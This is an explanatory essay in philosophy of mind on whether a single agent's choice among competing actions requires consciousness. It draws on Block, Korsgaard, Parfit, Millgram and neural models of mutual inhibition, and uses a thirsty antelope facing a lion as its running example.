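# Does unified action-selection require consciousness?

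## What does the question mean?

An animal has many needs but only one body. When a thirsty antelope reaches a waterhole and sees a lion on the far bank, thirst draws it towards the water and fear drives it away. It can't do both at once, so it has to select one action and keep to it long enough to drink or escape. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* opens with choices of this kind, such as whether to approach or retreat, or to fight or flee, because an animal's survival can depend on them. Philosophers and scientists of the mind disagree about whether making these choices requires consciousness. Perhaps the antelope manages to do one thing because the water, the lion and the thirst all come together in a single experience. Or perhaps unconscious processes are enough to select the action, and any experience the antelope has needs some other explanation.

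The antelope's problem is called action selection, which means settling which of several competing actions a system performs next. This definition doesn't mention anyone who does the selecting. According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, the winning action can emerge from interaction among parallel channels that run from sensors to motors, with no higher module that surveys the options and picks one. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, a paper on a robot whose controller imitates a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, lists what a good mechanism must do. It should favour the best-supported competitor and switch cleanly between actions. It should also give the winner free use of the motor apparatus and keep the losers from interfering, so that an antelope doesn't lower its head to drink while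 its hind legs run.

Action selection is unified when its result governs the whole system, so that the system's parts do not pursue incompatible actions. Each antelope in a herd at a waterhole selects its own actions, but if half of them run while the rest keep drinking, the herd has not acted as one. A system has system-level integration when its parts interact so that each part's contribution to action depends on the states of the others. An antelope's nervous system has this integration if its drive to drink weakens when a nearby lion stands up, and its drive to flee weakens as it becomes more dehydrated.

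### The argument in three steps

The case for thinking that unified action-selection requires consciousness runs like this:

1. An agent that persists must settle on single actions.
2. Settling on single actions takes system-level integration.
3. Integration of that kind is consciousness, or brings consciousness with it.

A person can accept some steps of the argument and reject others. Someone might agree that the antelope must do one thing at a time but think a simple mechanism is enough, such as a flight reflex that stops every other activity when it fires and that nothing else in the animal can influence. This would settle conflicts, but it wouldn't be integration, because the other activities would depend on the reflex without affecting it. Someone else might agree that integration is necessary but regard it as nothing more than control engineering. A third person might believe that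 integration always produces experience, but also that animals can thrive while parts of them work at cross purposes. That person would accept the third step and reject the first.

Biologists have a reason to believe something like the second step. In the race model, the oldest model of how a brain chooses between two actions, separate populations of neurons gather the evidence for each action, and the first to reach a threshold wins. If the two pathways are completely independent, both can cross the threshold together and one decision can overwrite the other. *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* concludes that choosing among such behaviours requires pathways that interact and converge.

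But two groups of cells that inhibit each other already interact, and few people suppose that such a pair feels anything. The argument may therefore use "integration" in two senses, a thin one that makes the second step plausible and a rich one that makes the third step plausible. A defender has to name one sort of integration that makes both steps plausible. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), a review of theories of consciousness, describes two candidates. The neuroscientist Björn Merker proposes that the core of the conscious state lies in upper-brainstem systems that combine the body, the space for action and the ranking of motives. Integrated information theory identifies experience with a certain kind of causal structure.

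### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The third step also changes with the meaning of "consciousness". *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes two senses of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, such as having a parched throat. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the rational control of action. Block gives report the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. "Consciousness" on its own usually means phenomenal consciousness, and the dispute about the antelope uses the word in that sense.

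On the access reading, the third step is nearly trivial. If the water, the lion and the thirst are integrated so that they jointly determine what the antelope does, then information about them is already available for controlling action. The only remaining question is whether that control counts as "rational". On the phenomenal reading, the step needs an argument, and the one Block criticizes is tempting but bad.

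The bad argument starts from blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a region of the visual field in which they say they see nothing, yet when pressed to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they do far better than chance. But they don't act on the information unprompted. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, though Block notes that real patients probably could not make out a glass there at all. Several writers inferred that experience must be what lets information guide action. Block objects that the patient lacks access as well as experience. The missing access already explains the failure to reach, so these writers need further grounds for attributing it to the missing experience. Block does not rule out that the missing experience caused the missing access.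 That hypothesis is reasonable, but blindsight alone doesn't establish it.

To distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself. Facts about the blind field pop into his thoughts, much as the solution to a problem might, and he acts on them freely while insisting that he sees nothing. His visual state would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block knows of no real case. This is some evidence that experience affects performance, since otherwise one might expect brain damage to sometimes remove experience and leave performance intact. But an injury that removes experience may also destroy the mechanisms of access.

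Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige doubt that the evidence supports a strong distinction between two kinds of consciousness, because no measurement could establish that experience and access occur separately. They may well be right, but a question about experience is still different from a question about access, and an answer to one answers the other only if someone shows that the two coincide. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige themselves keep the questions separate when they discuss action. They write that known brain mechanisms resolve competition over a single body without conscious access, so competition is not sufficient for access. They add that competition might still be necessary for it.

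### What "requires" can mean

Unified action-selection might require consciousness by definition. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives the kidney as an example of something science defines by its role, which is filtering the blood. If the meaning of "acting as one agent" included experience in the same way, knowing that antelopes act as single agents would be enough to conclude that they are conscious. One coherent description of a unified agent without consciousness would show that the requirement does not hold by definition. Block's paper on the two kinds of consciousness describes a possible example, a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain does not support experience. He thinks the description is coherent but concedes that this is very controversial.

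A requirement can also hold by the laws of nature. A machine that runs forever without fuel is easy to describe but impossible to build. Because the unfeeling robot may be impossible in the same way, describing one doesn't refute this kind of requirement. A sceptic would have to find or build one.

A weaker claim is that consciousness may have evolved because it was the best available way to get an animal to act as a unit. Block's comparison with a hydraulic computer fits this claim. The computer depends on water to compute and would stop if the water were drained, but an electrical computer with the same organisation needs no water. Similarly, consciousness might do the integrating in antelopes, while an agent built differently might manage without it.

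If every animal that can resolve conflicts like the antelope's proved to be conscious, that would fit the claim about natural law and the claim about a favoured design equally well. Those animals share a long evolutionary history and much of their construction, so we would need to study a system built differently to tell which claim was right. A single unconscious animal that resolved such conflicts would refute the claim about natural law, but the claim about design could still be true if the animal resolved them worse or less efficiently.

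It is also easy to confuse the claim that whatever selects actions in a unified way is conscious with its converse, that whatever is conscious selects actions. Block describes an animal in which brain damage has destroyed the centres of reasoning and rational control but spared experience. He argues mainly that such a case is conceivable, but he adds that one of the two main visual pathways in primates seems more closely tied to experience than the other, so actual damage might separate experience from control. If such an animal exists, it is conscious without selecting actions, and the converse is false. Even then, the antelope at the waterhole might need consciousness to choose.

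### Function, causal organisation and implementation

People who think that an agent needs integration often add that the need is "functional", meaning that it concerns the work a system does, whatever the system is made of. A committee vote illustrates an ambiguity in this claim. The count's function is to turn ballots into a result, which is "carried" if the ayes outnumber the noes and "lost" otherwise. A clerk can do this by hand, or a scanner can do it electronically. Each is a different implementation of the function, a set of physical parts and connections that performs it.

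Two clerks can work out the result of a vote by hand in different ways. One sorts the ballots into piles, counts each pile and compares the totals. The other pairs ayes with noes, sets the pairs aside and looks at what remains. They always reach the same result, though the second clerk never works out how many ayes there were. Their procedures differ in causal organisation, the pattern of internal causes and effects that leads from ballots to result. An engineer could build a machine that pairs off ballots as the second clerk does. It would share that clerk's causal organisation, even though the two would have almost no physical parts in common.

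*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) describes this middle level more exactly as "causal topology", the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements a computation when its states map onto the formal states so that each formal transition corresponds to a reliable causal one. The reliability requirement excludes lucky matches. A broken scanner that would print "carried" whatever the ballots were has not counted them, even if "carried" is the correct result.

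Most properties can be lost even when causal topology is preserved. An aeroplane moved to the ground with its internal causal pattern intact is no longer flying, and a gut replaced piece by piece with metal that keeps up the same pattern will at some point stop digesting. Chalmers holds that mental properties cannot be lost this way, except those that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge. This is fairly easy to accept for beliefs and other states defined by what they do. For experience, he relies on a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips, and that part of his case is much more open to dispute.

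So "the necessity is functional" may mean that only input and output matter, or that the inner organisation matters too. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) describes a machine on which these two readings differ. Programmers take every string that a judge could type in an hour and write one sensible reply to each, as Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles might. They then write one reply to each possible continuation, and so on until the hour runs out. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored answer. Block says it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", although it converses as well as the aunt would.

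A similar table could list an antelope's next movement for every possible history of sights, smells and bodily signals. An antelope controlled by this table would do one thing at a time and never dither, though nothing inside it would weigh thirst against fear. It would have unified action-selection if only input and output matter, but would merely appear to have it if inner organisation matters too. Block notes that his machine is logically possible but physically impossible, because there are too many strings for them all to exist, and the antelope's table would have the same problem. The example therefore counts against the claim that selecting single actions requires integration by definition, but not against the claim that the laws of nature make integration unavoidable.

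### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalism is the view that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. Logical behaviourism, its predecessor and rival, tried to define mental states by input and output alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates behaviourism with the proposal that "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she will tend to drink if someone offers her water. The antelope is a counterexample, since it is thirsty and has water in front of it but runs because it is also afraid. Functionalists therefore define each state by its causal relations to other mental states as well as to stimulation and behaviour, so on their view some inner organisation always matters.

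Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, like the claim that water is H2O. His main argument against identifying mental states with brain states was that very different bodies seem able to share the same mental state. If even one psychological term, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical and chemical basis in each, the brain-state theory fails. The possibility of carrying out one function in physically different ways is called multiple realisability.

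Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a term exists, but he had not shown that one does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* identifies the claim that mental states are multiply realisable as the most disputed premise in the argument from multiple realisability against reducing psychology to physical theory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recent critics question whether multiple realisability is as widespread as philosophers had assumed.

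Functionalists also disagree about where the definitions come from. Some think they spell out what ordinary words such as "thirst" already mean, so a link between unified action and consciousness could follow from the meanings of the words. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, leave the definitions to scientific psychology, so any link would have to be discovered. Both groups still need to defend the third step of the argument, because even if some organisation suffices for experience, it may not be the organisation that unified action requires.

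In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a body like a human one with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man follows a single rule, which tells him to press a certain button and change the card on a board when a certain card is showing and a certain light comes on. Together they reproduce the pattern of states, inputs and outputs that describes a particular person. Block suspects that a theory that grants this robot a mind is too "liberal", meaning that it ascribes minds to things that have none. He argues that any version strict enough to avoid this fault will be "chauvinist" and deny minds to creatures that have them. Putnam had stipulated that nothing capable of pain can have parts with the same kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. This would exclude the robot too, but Putnam did not explain why having parts that feel should prevent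 a whole from feeling. At the waterhole, the robot would either drink or run, as the person it copies would. Anyone who holds that unified action brings experience with it must either accept that the robot feels thirst or say what its organisation lacks.

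## Why must an agent settle on one action, now and over time?

### One set of muscles

An antelope uses its neck both to lower its head to drink and to raise it to watch the lion, and it can't do both at once. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington called the motor neurons that connect the spinal cord to a muscle the "final common path". Reflexes that start in different parts of the body can reach the same muscle only through these neurons, so any competition between them has to be resolved there at the latest. Otherwise, the muscle responds to a mixture of signals.

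In 1975 the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended this idea from muscles to whole activities in their paper *The behavioural final common path*. They assumed that an observer can always sort an animal's behaviour into mutually exclusive classes. Drinking and galloping, for example, belong to different classes because an antelope can't do both at once. If behaviour can be sorted this way, the tendencies to perform different activities must compete, and the animal can act on only one at a time.

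This argument applies only where activities need the same parts of the body. An antelope can drink while its heart beats and its ears swivel, without having to choose between them. Even when activities do conflict, the antelope "must" settle on one only in the sense that it is unlikely to live long if it often fails to.

### A common currency for hunger and thirst

Suppose the antelope is short of 600 grams of food and 2 litres of water. Neither shortage is larger, because grams of food can't be compared directly with litres of water. McFarland and Sibly argued that an animal that ranks its needs must have a common currency, a single scale for comparing different needs.

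Suppose every 100 grams of missing food adds 1 point to the antelope's tendency to graze, and every half litre of missing water adds 2 points to its tendency to drink. If it is short of 600 grams of food and 2 litres of water, grazing scores 6 and drinking scores 8, so it drinks. After half a litre, drinking also scores 6, and after one more sip the antelope switches to grazing. The two scores are equal whenever the missing food in grams is 400 times the missing water in litres. On a graph of missing food against missing water, this is a straight line, and the antelope grazes on one side of it and drinks on the other.

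The scale can also reflect how easy each thing is to get. If the grass is so sparse that the antelope can eat at only half the usual rate, a sensible rule would halve the grazing score to 3. The antelope would then drink until it was only three-quarters of a litre short.

An animal that followed this rule exactly would dither when it reached the line. A mouthful of grass would tip the choice back to drinking, and a sip of water would tip it back to eating. If the grass and the water were far apart, the antelope would spend its day walking between them. It therefore needs to give extra weight to whatever it is already doing, and brain circuits that keep a choice stable might supply that weight.

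The argument for a common currency assumes that the animal's choices are consistent. If an antelope in the same condition preferred grass to water, water to salt and salt to grass, no set of scores could represent its preferences. The argument also assumes that needs trade off against each other. An antelope could instead follow a fixed order of priority: flee if a lion is close, otherwise drink if it is thirsty at all, and otherwise graze. It could then settle every conflict without an exchange rate between fear and thirst. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013), a paper about human choice, notes that weights can't represent a ranking in which one kind of reason always comes before another.

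Even if an antelope's choices fit a single scale perfectly, the scale might exist only in the observer's description. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl behaves as if it were minimising its height, though nothing in the ball measures height. Similarly, interacting neurons could produce consistent choices without any neuron or group of neurons representing the scale. The arithmetic is also the same whether or not the antelope feels hungry or thirsty.

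### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the same fact about bodies and uses it to explain what makes someone one person. Her paper *Personal identity and the unity of agency* (1996) replies to Derek Parfit, who defended a view he called Reductionism in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit held that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of related physical and mental events, and that no further fact, such as the existence of a soul, makes the events belong to one person. He compared persons to nations, which exist but consist only of citizens living together in certain ways on a territory.

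Parfit found this liberating. He had felt as if he were speeding through a glass tunnel toward darkness, and when he changed his mind the walls disappeared. He also thought it affects how much reason people have to care about their own futures. If no deep fact makes the person who will occupy my body in thirty years the same as me, it isn't obvious why I should treat that person's desires as mine.

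Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that there is no deep fact. She thinks that people nevertheless have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents. Her argument has five parts:

1. A person at any moment is a bundle of motives, activities and experiences, and some of the motives conflict.
2. These motives share one body, which accomplishes nothing if it receives contradictory orders, so the conflicts have to end in one course of action.
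3. A person who deliberates has to think of herself as choosing among her desires, on some principle that she regards as her own.
4. The things people choose take time, so a person who chooses has to identify with her future as well as her present.
5. She therefore has to regard herself as one agent, now and over time, whether or not any metaphysical fact makes her one.

Korsgaard imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree and send contradictory orders to the limbs, so neither half gets anything done. She concludes that the need to act with a single body makes someone one person at a particular moment.

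The claim about deliberation describes how choosing looks to the person choosing. Someone deciding whether to finish a letter or go to bed has to look for a reason, rather than wait to see which desire moves her. She might take the strength of a desire as her reason, but that is different from simply being moved by it. In Korsgaard's view, this commits her to some way of choosing that represents her rather than any one of her desires.

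Korsgaard explains how this unity extends over time by looking at what people choose. A lasting body isn't enough, because it could house a series of agents, each unified for only a moment. But careers and friendships make sense only over long periods, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future. Korsgaard concludes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that someone leads one life because she is one person.

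Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to picture a person as a succession of selves who take turns in a body and have to cooperate, because this assumes that the present self already has reasons of its own, separate from those of later selves. A woman who now identifies herself as someone training to be a doctor has to identify with her future to be who she is today.

Parfit could answer that if unity is only a means of coordination, it needn't belong to individual humans. Korsgaard accepts much of this, agreeing that agents come in different sizes and that a group can make itself into one, as citizens do when they form a state. But she argues that practical necessity can be overwhelming, and that the need to act together is more pressing for the psychological functions in one body than for any group of citizens.

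Korsgaard also concedes that the human body is the basic unit of agency only with present technology. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a society that replicates each person over thirty in new matter once a year. Korsgaard would count the resulting "series-person" as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. She would not count a set of simultaneous copies as one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. The body therefore matters because of its function, which something else could perform.

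### Is the unity of consciousness a unity of action?

Korsgaard treats the unity of consciousness as one instance of the unity of agency that comes from having a body. She regards consciousness as a feature of certain activities, such as looking, remembering and moving voluntarily, and its unity as the ability to coordinate them. An animal stalking its prey moves consciously, though it is aware of the scent and the grass and probably not of the fact that it is stalking. Korsgaard doesn't think that actions or experiences need a single subject to unify them, though people often explain the unity of consciousness by supposing that all of a person's experiences belong to one.

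If Korsgaard is right, a single experience can't bring the antelope's thirst and fear together, because the unity of its experience consists in the coordination that people want experience to explain. She also writes that it is misleading to say someone must be conscious to perform activities such as voluntary action, since being able to perform them is all that being conscious amounts to.

That argument works well if "consciousness" means a kind of practical competence, but it is much less convincing if the word means phenomenal consciousness. Korsgaard points out that two people who communicate can integrate their functions and become a single agent for some activity. Two friends carrying a sofa downstairs may coordinate perfectly and notice no difficulty. But if one has a sore back and the other smells burning toast, nobody experiences both. The friends have unity of action without unity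 of experience, so unity of experience must involve more than coordination. Korsgaard could reply that the friends coordinate less thoroughly than the parts of one brain do, but she would still have to explain why more coordination should produce a shared experience.

### Are agents unified, or must they only think so?

The argument from having one body is about what happens to creatures whose parts disagree, so it applies to antelopes as well as to people. But it shows only that these creatures need to settle on one action, not that they always do. The need is also modest, since it requires only that incompatible orders don't reach the limbs together. A flight reflex that stops every other activity would meet it.

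The argument from deliberation supports a richer unity, but only as something the deliberator has to assume. Korsgaard allows that when a person makes a choice, the strongest desire may in fact win, but she would object to treating the deliberator's assumption as less important than that explanation. Following Kant, she holds that we can look at our actions from a theoretical standpoint, to explain and predict them, and from a practical standpoint, to justify and choose them. Anyone who calls agency an illusion because it doesn't appear in the explanation has assumed that the theoretical standpoint takes priority, which she thinks is the very point in dispute.

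This is a fair reply to Parfit, since the dispute is about how people should treat their future selves. It helps much less with the antelope, which presumably never asks itself which of its desires to endorse. Whether an antelope's parts form one agent, and whether this requires consciousness, are questions about how the animal works.

Korsgaard later defended a stronger thesis in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), arguing that people make themselves into agents by acting on principles, and that a being who identified with each impulse in turn would be a "mere heap" of impulses. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that agency requires principles. Korsgaard seems to think it does because a person can always step back from a desire and see it as one more force at work in her. Garnett replies that a person can step back from a principle too. In practice, people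 stop reflecting at some point and act on whatever they haven't yet stepped back from.

Garnett borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that the balance of reasons favours giving up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers she can't bring herself to do it. She sides with her desire to keep the child without adopting any rule for other mothers, or even for herself with another child. Garnett sees no good reason to deny that she is an agent.

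Garnett's main complaint is that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. An agent might be unified because it has a procedure by which a part can speak for the whole, as a foreign minister can speak for a country, or because its procedure produces harmony. The argument that an agent must have unity supports at most the need for a procedure. Harmony may be a merit that some agents have and others lack, like agility. Garnett compares the mistake to arguing that republican constitutions are defective because every constitution needs unity and republican ones divide power.

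Korsgaard's example of disharmony is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting book in a shop window, and meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard says that Jeremy's habit of following his strongest desire makes him almost incapable of effective action. Garnett answers that Jeremy sticks throughout to his principle of following his strongest desire. A person with steadier values could have the same evening if the book were a rare present for his father and the friend were someone he loved.

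Jeremy does one thing at a time, and his muscles never receive conflicting signals, but he still gets nothing done. An antelope that behaved this way would never finish drinking. Having only one set of muscles therefore can't explain why agents need to persist with what they start. We also need the fact that most goals take time to reach. Garnett's version of the story shows that an agent can also fail to finish anything because of bad luck, so failing to finish doesn't prove that an agent is divided.

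The other example, from Parfit, concerns conflict over decades. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but expects to grow conservative. He signs a contract to give it away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself and fails as an agent. But as Garnett says, a thoroughly virtuous person with good evidence that she would decline morally might have a duty to take the same precautions. She would be in conflict with her future self but no less an agent now.

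### Segmented agency

Millgram thinks breaks of this sort are a normal and often good part of human life. He argues against the view that a set of stable commitments makes someone a single agent over time, and he takes the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory as the best version of that view. For Bratman, a policy is an open-ended plan to do something whenever certain circumstances arise. Some policies determine what counts as a reason. For example, a hiring committee might decide to give great weight to an applicant's field and none to seniority. Millgram compares long-term policies of this kind to a spine, because they connect a person's decisions across the years.

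According to Millgram, humans are "serial hyperspecializers" who master one narrow way of living and, when it stops working, move on to another. Each way of living has its own policies, and usually no further policy connects these sets over a whole life. He calls such agents segmented rather than fragmented, because they may be perfectly coherent within each segment.

His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. As the persecution gets worse, his supervisor tells him things are bound to improve. If he follows his policies, he will probably die. If he drops them and flees, he can't be acting on a policy, because none of his policies covers this situation. Yet we would say he is thinking for himself, perhaps more than he ever has.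 A theory that counts a choice as fully the agent's own only when his standing policies endorse it would wrongly deny that fleeing is fully the professor's own choice.

Philosophers often respond by looking for a policy that would have covered the emergency. Millgram answers that even if every situation has a suitable policy, there may be no single policy that suits them all. AI researchers looked for something similar in the 1980s, when they tried to build intelligent machines out of rules, and gave up. Besides, people develop special vocabularies for each way of living, and no one can adopt a rule stated in terms they don't yet understand.

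Millgram suggests that feelings such as boredom and frustration can guide people between segments by showing them that something is going badly, though he admits he doesn't have a full account of how this works. He compares the change to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly while remaining the same animal. A person who changes careers and cities may rightly discard most of her old goals and even most of her memories, and the change can still benefit the person she was.

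Korsgaard could accept much of this. She holds that people can survive drastic change if they bring it about themselves, so the professor's escape could count as his own. But on her account he acts for himself by identifying with a principle, and here he is abandoning the principles he identified with. None of this affects the argument from one body, because even between segments the professor can't both stay in Germany and leave. Continuity of plans over a lifetime, though, seems to be something people have to varying degrees and sometimes do better without.

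Millgram remarks that an action governed by one of Bratman's policies need not be conscious either, unless we adopt a theory of consciousness that implies that it is. He mentions Korsgaard's as a theory that might.

### What lasts through sleep and anaesthesia?

Plans also survive much more ordinary interruptions. Suppose a woman plans to sell her house after she recovers from an operation. Under general anaesthesia she doesn't deliberate, and if the drugs work properly she doesn't experience anything. A week later she puts the house up for sale. It would be very odd to deny that she is the agent who formed the intention. If agents lasted only as long as an unbroken stream of experience, she would have ceased to exist during the operation, and all of us would cease to exist whenever we slept without dreaming.

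Korsgaard has a plausible explanation of why people find this puzzling. She thinks we picture consciousness as a lit room or a tunnel that somehow continues through deep sleep and anaesthesia, and memory as direct access to an earlier part of it. In her view, memory is just one way of knowing what happened.

The woman's intention was still stored while she was unconscious, presumably in the connections among her neurons, and so were her skills and preferences. But stored aims make her the same agent only if they direct a single course of action. If someone copied them all into two bodies, one of the resulting women could sell the house while the other moved back in. By Korsgaard's test of a common life, the two would not be one agent.

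The woman doesn't need to keep all of her aims either. She might wake up and decide that she loves the house. If Millgram is right, she could eventually replace nearly all of her aims and still be the same person. She seems to need enough stored organisation to resume control of her body and carry on from where she was, and she can have that without experiencing anything.

Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can accept all of this and say that an agent needs experience to act, but not to persist between actions. Similarly, a car needs a running engine to move, but still exists when it is parked. Anaesthesia is therefore good evidence that experience doesn't hold an agent together over time, but it leaves open whether the woman had to be conscious to form her intention or to pick up the phone.

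### Eight criteria for an agent that causes things

The woman's body was also busy while she was unconscious. Her cells went on using energy, repairing themselves and replacing their materials. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, make this kind of self-maintenance part of what it takes to be an agent. They want to explain how a whole organism can cause something, when it may seem that the real cause is always one of its parts, its environment or the particles it is made of. They propose eight criteria:

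| Criterion | What a system needs |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, such as a cell membrane, that helps it stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside it, so that the environment influences its behaviour without dictating it |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constrain one another, so that no single part determines what it does |
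| Low-level indeterminacy | Events at the smallest physical scale that don't completely fix what happens next |
| Multiple realisability | Higher-level patterns that have the same effect whichever low-level arrangement produces them |
| Historicity | A history of evolution or learning that explains why signals affect it as they do |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system |

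An organism persists by constantly rebuilding itself, unlike a rock, which persists because it is hard and chemically inert. The organism's atoms come and go, but the pattern of its processes lasts. The unconscious woman persisted in this way throughout her operation. This persistence is more basic than the kind Korsgaard describes, because a creature can have it without any plans.

Some bacteria swim towards food, and biologists have traced the pathway from the receptor that detects the food to the flagellum that drives the cell. The cell's metabolic state continually modifies this pathway, so the same food can produce a different response. Potter and Mitchell conclude that it would be wrong to call the pathway alone the cause of the swimming. This supports the claim that agents need system-level integration. They also claim that no part of such a system determines its behaviour, because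 every part depends on the others. That is harder to accept, because parts that affect each other can still have distinct roles that we can identify, as a thermostat and a boiler do.

Potter and Mitchell use "multiple realisability" more narrowly than Putnam did when he compared mammals with octopuses. Their main example is a neuron that fires when it receives enough signals within a certain time, whatever the exact timing of each signal. Many different arrangements of signals have the same effect, so the effect depends on the overall pattern. This could be true even if only neurons could produce the pattern, so it doesn't show that an agent could be made of something else. They do say, separately, that living things may not be the only agents.

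The requirement of low-level indeterminacy is more doubtful. Its proponents argue that chance at the smallest scale leaves room for larger patterns to make a difference. But small variations in voltage don't change a pocket calculator's answers, which depend on the overall pattern of high and low voltages whether or not physics is deterministic.

The last criterion adds to the argument from shared muscles, because sharing a resource does not guarantee cooperation. Two enemies handcuffed together share a resource, but they may go on struggling until both starve. The parts of an animal's body usually work together because natural selection favours whole organisms that survive and reproduce. A muscle cell in an antelope has no descendants outside the antelope's body, so its genes get passed on only if the antelope, or a relative that shares them, has offspring.

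Potter and Mitchell say that an agent's reasons need not be conscious, and that most won't be. All eight of their criteria for agency come in degrees, and a bacterium satisfies many of them to some extent. If bacteria feel nothing, then the integration that makes something a simple agent isn't enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks that integration produces experience could reply that bacteria do have a little experience, or that experience requires much more integration than they have.

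### Which movements are a person's own?

Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, uses integration to answer the narrower question of what distinguishes a person's actions from things that merely happen in her body, such as heartbeats. Bianchi starts from the philosopher John Hyman's theory that an action belongs to a human being as a whole only if it results from the integrated workings of her motor and cognitive systems. Hyman doesn't require an intention, so ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's weight to keep one's balance and talking in one's sleep can all count as the person's own actions.

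Bianchi finds Hyman's definition both too narrow and too broad. It seems to exclude doing a sum in one's head or thinking about justice, because these activities don't always depend on the motor system. Brain studies often find motor activity during thought, but that activity may only accompany the thinking, and the studies mostly concern thoughts about bodily movement. The definition would also count becoming afraid at the sight of a snake as something a person does, because it involves changes in both her cognitive and motor systems, but fear seems to be something that happens to her.

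Bianchi proposes instead that an action belongs to the whole person when it results from her executive system integrating her other systems. Psychologists use "executive system" for a collection of processes that keep information in mind, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. When someone searches a tree for a robin, these processes keep an image of the bird in memory, direct the eyes and screen out irrelevant noises. Many of these processes are unconscious, so on Bianchi's account a movement can be fully a person's own even if she isn't conscious of making it.

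The definition covers mental arithmetic and excludes heartbeats, but it may not cover everything Hyman wanted to include. Bianchi's example of ducking is a boxer, who is already watching his opponent and ignoring the crowd. A pedestrian who ducks an unexpected ball is a harder case, and Bianchi doesn't show that the executive system is involved. Bianchi leaves the case of talking in one's sleep to further research.

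Potter and Mitchell also describe integration in the brain, but they don't attribute it to any single system. In their account, many regions work in parallel and constrain one another until they collectively settle into a new state. Bianchi thinks the integration behind human actions is hierarchical to some degree, but doesn't say how much. He also allows that an anarchist commune might act as a unit without any executive part.

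## Does settling on one action take a central decision-maker?

A system can settle on one action without a central decision-maker. Whatever settles its actions is its decision-making locus, which may be one part, such as a region of the brain, or a pattern of interaction among many parts. The members of an anarchist commune, for example, can act together only if they influence each other enough to end up pursuing the same thing, and the parts of an animal are in a similar position. An antelope faced with both a lion and water may not need a single part that takes in both and selects an action, since even a pair of simple units can settle on an action without one.

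### Two units that inhibit each other

Suppose one group of neurons in the antelope makes it flee and another makes it drink. Each group receives an input, which is a number for how strongly the situation favours its action, and each group inhibits the other. The activity of each group settles at its own input minus *w* times the other group's activity, and it can't fall below zero:

- activity of the fleeing group = input to fleeing − *w* × activity of the drinking group
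- activity of the drinking group = input to drinking − *w* × activity of the fleeing group

Suppose the lion gives the fleeing group an input of 1.0 and thirst gives the drinking group 0.9. If *w* is 0.5, the activities settle at about 0.73 and 0.53. Both groups are still sending commands, so the antelope's muscles receive a mixture of both.

If *w* is 2, a fleeing group with an activity of 1.0 subtracts 2.0 from the drinking group's input. That input is only 0.9, so the drinking group's activity drops to zero and it no longer inhibits the fleeing group. But if the antelope was already drinking when the lion appeared, the drinking group's activity of 0.9 subtracts 1.8 from the fleeing group's input, which is only 1.0. The antelope keeps drinking until the input to the fleeing group exceeds 1.8.

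Strong inhibition has this effect because it makes small leads grow. When one group gets slightly ahead, it weakens the other, which then inhibits the leader less. If *w* is below 1, each round of this feedback is smaller than the one before, so the gap between the groups stops growing. If *w* is above 1, each round is larger, so the gap grows until one group is silent.

A *w* of 0.95 would be enough to silence the drinking group in this example, since 0.95 is more than 0.9. But the antelope's single action would then depend only on its present inputs and not on what it was already doing, so it would have no persistence. Persistence requires a *w* above 1, which gives the current activity the extra weight that prevents dithering between grass and water. If hunger stays at 0.8, a drinking antelope keeps drinking until the input from thirst drops to 0.4.

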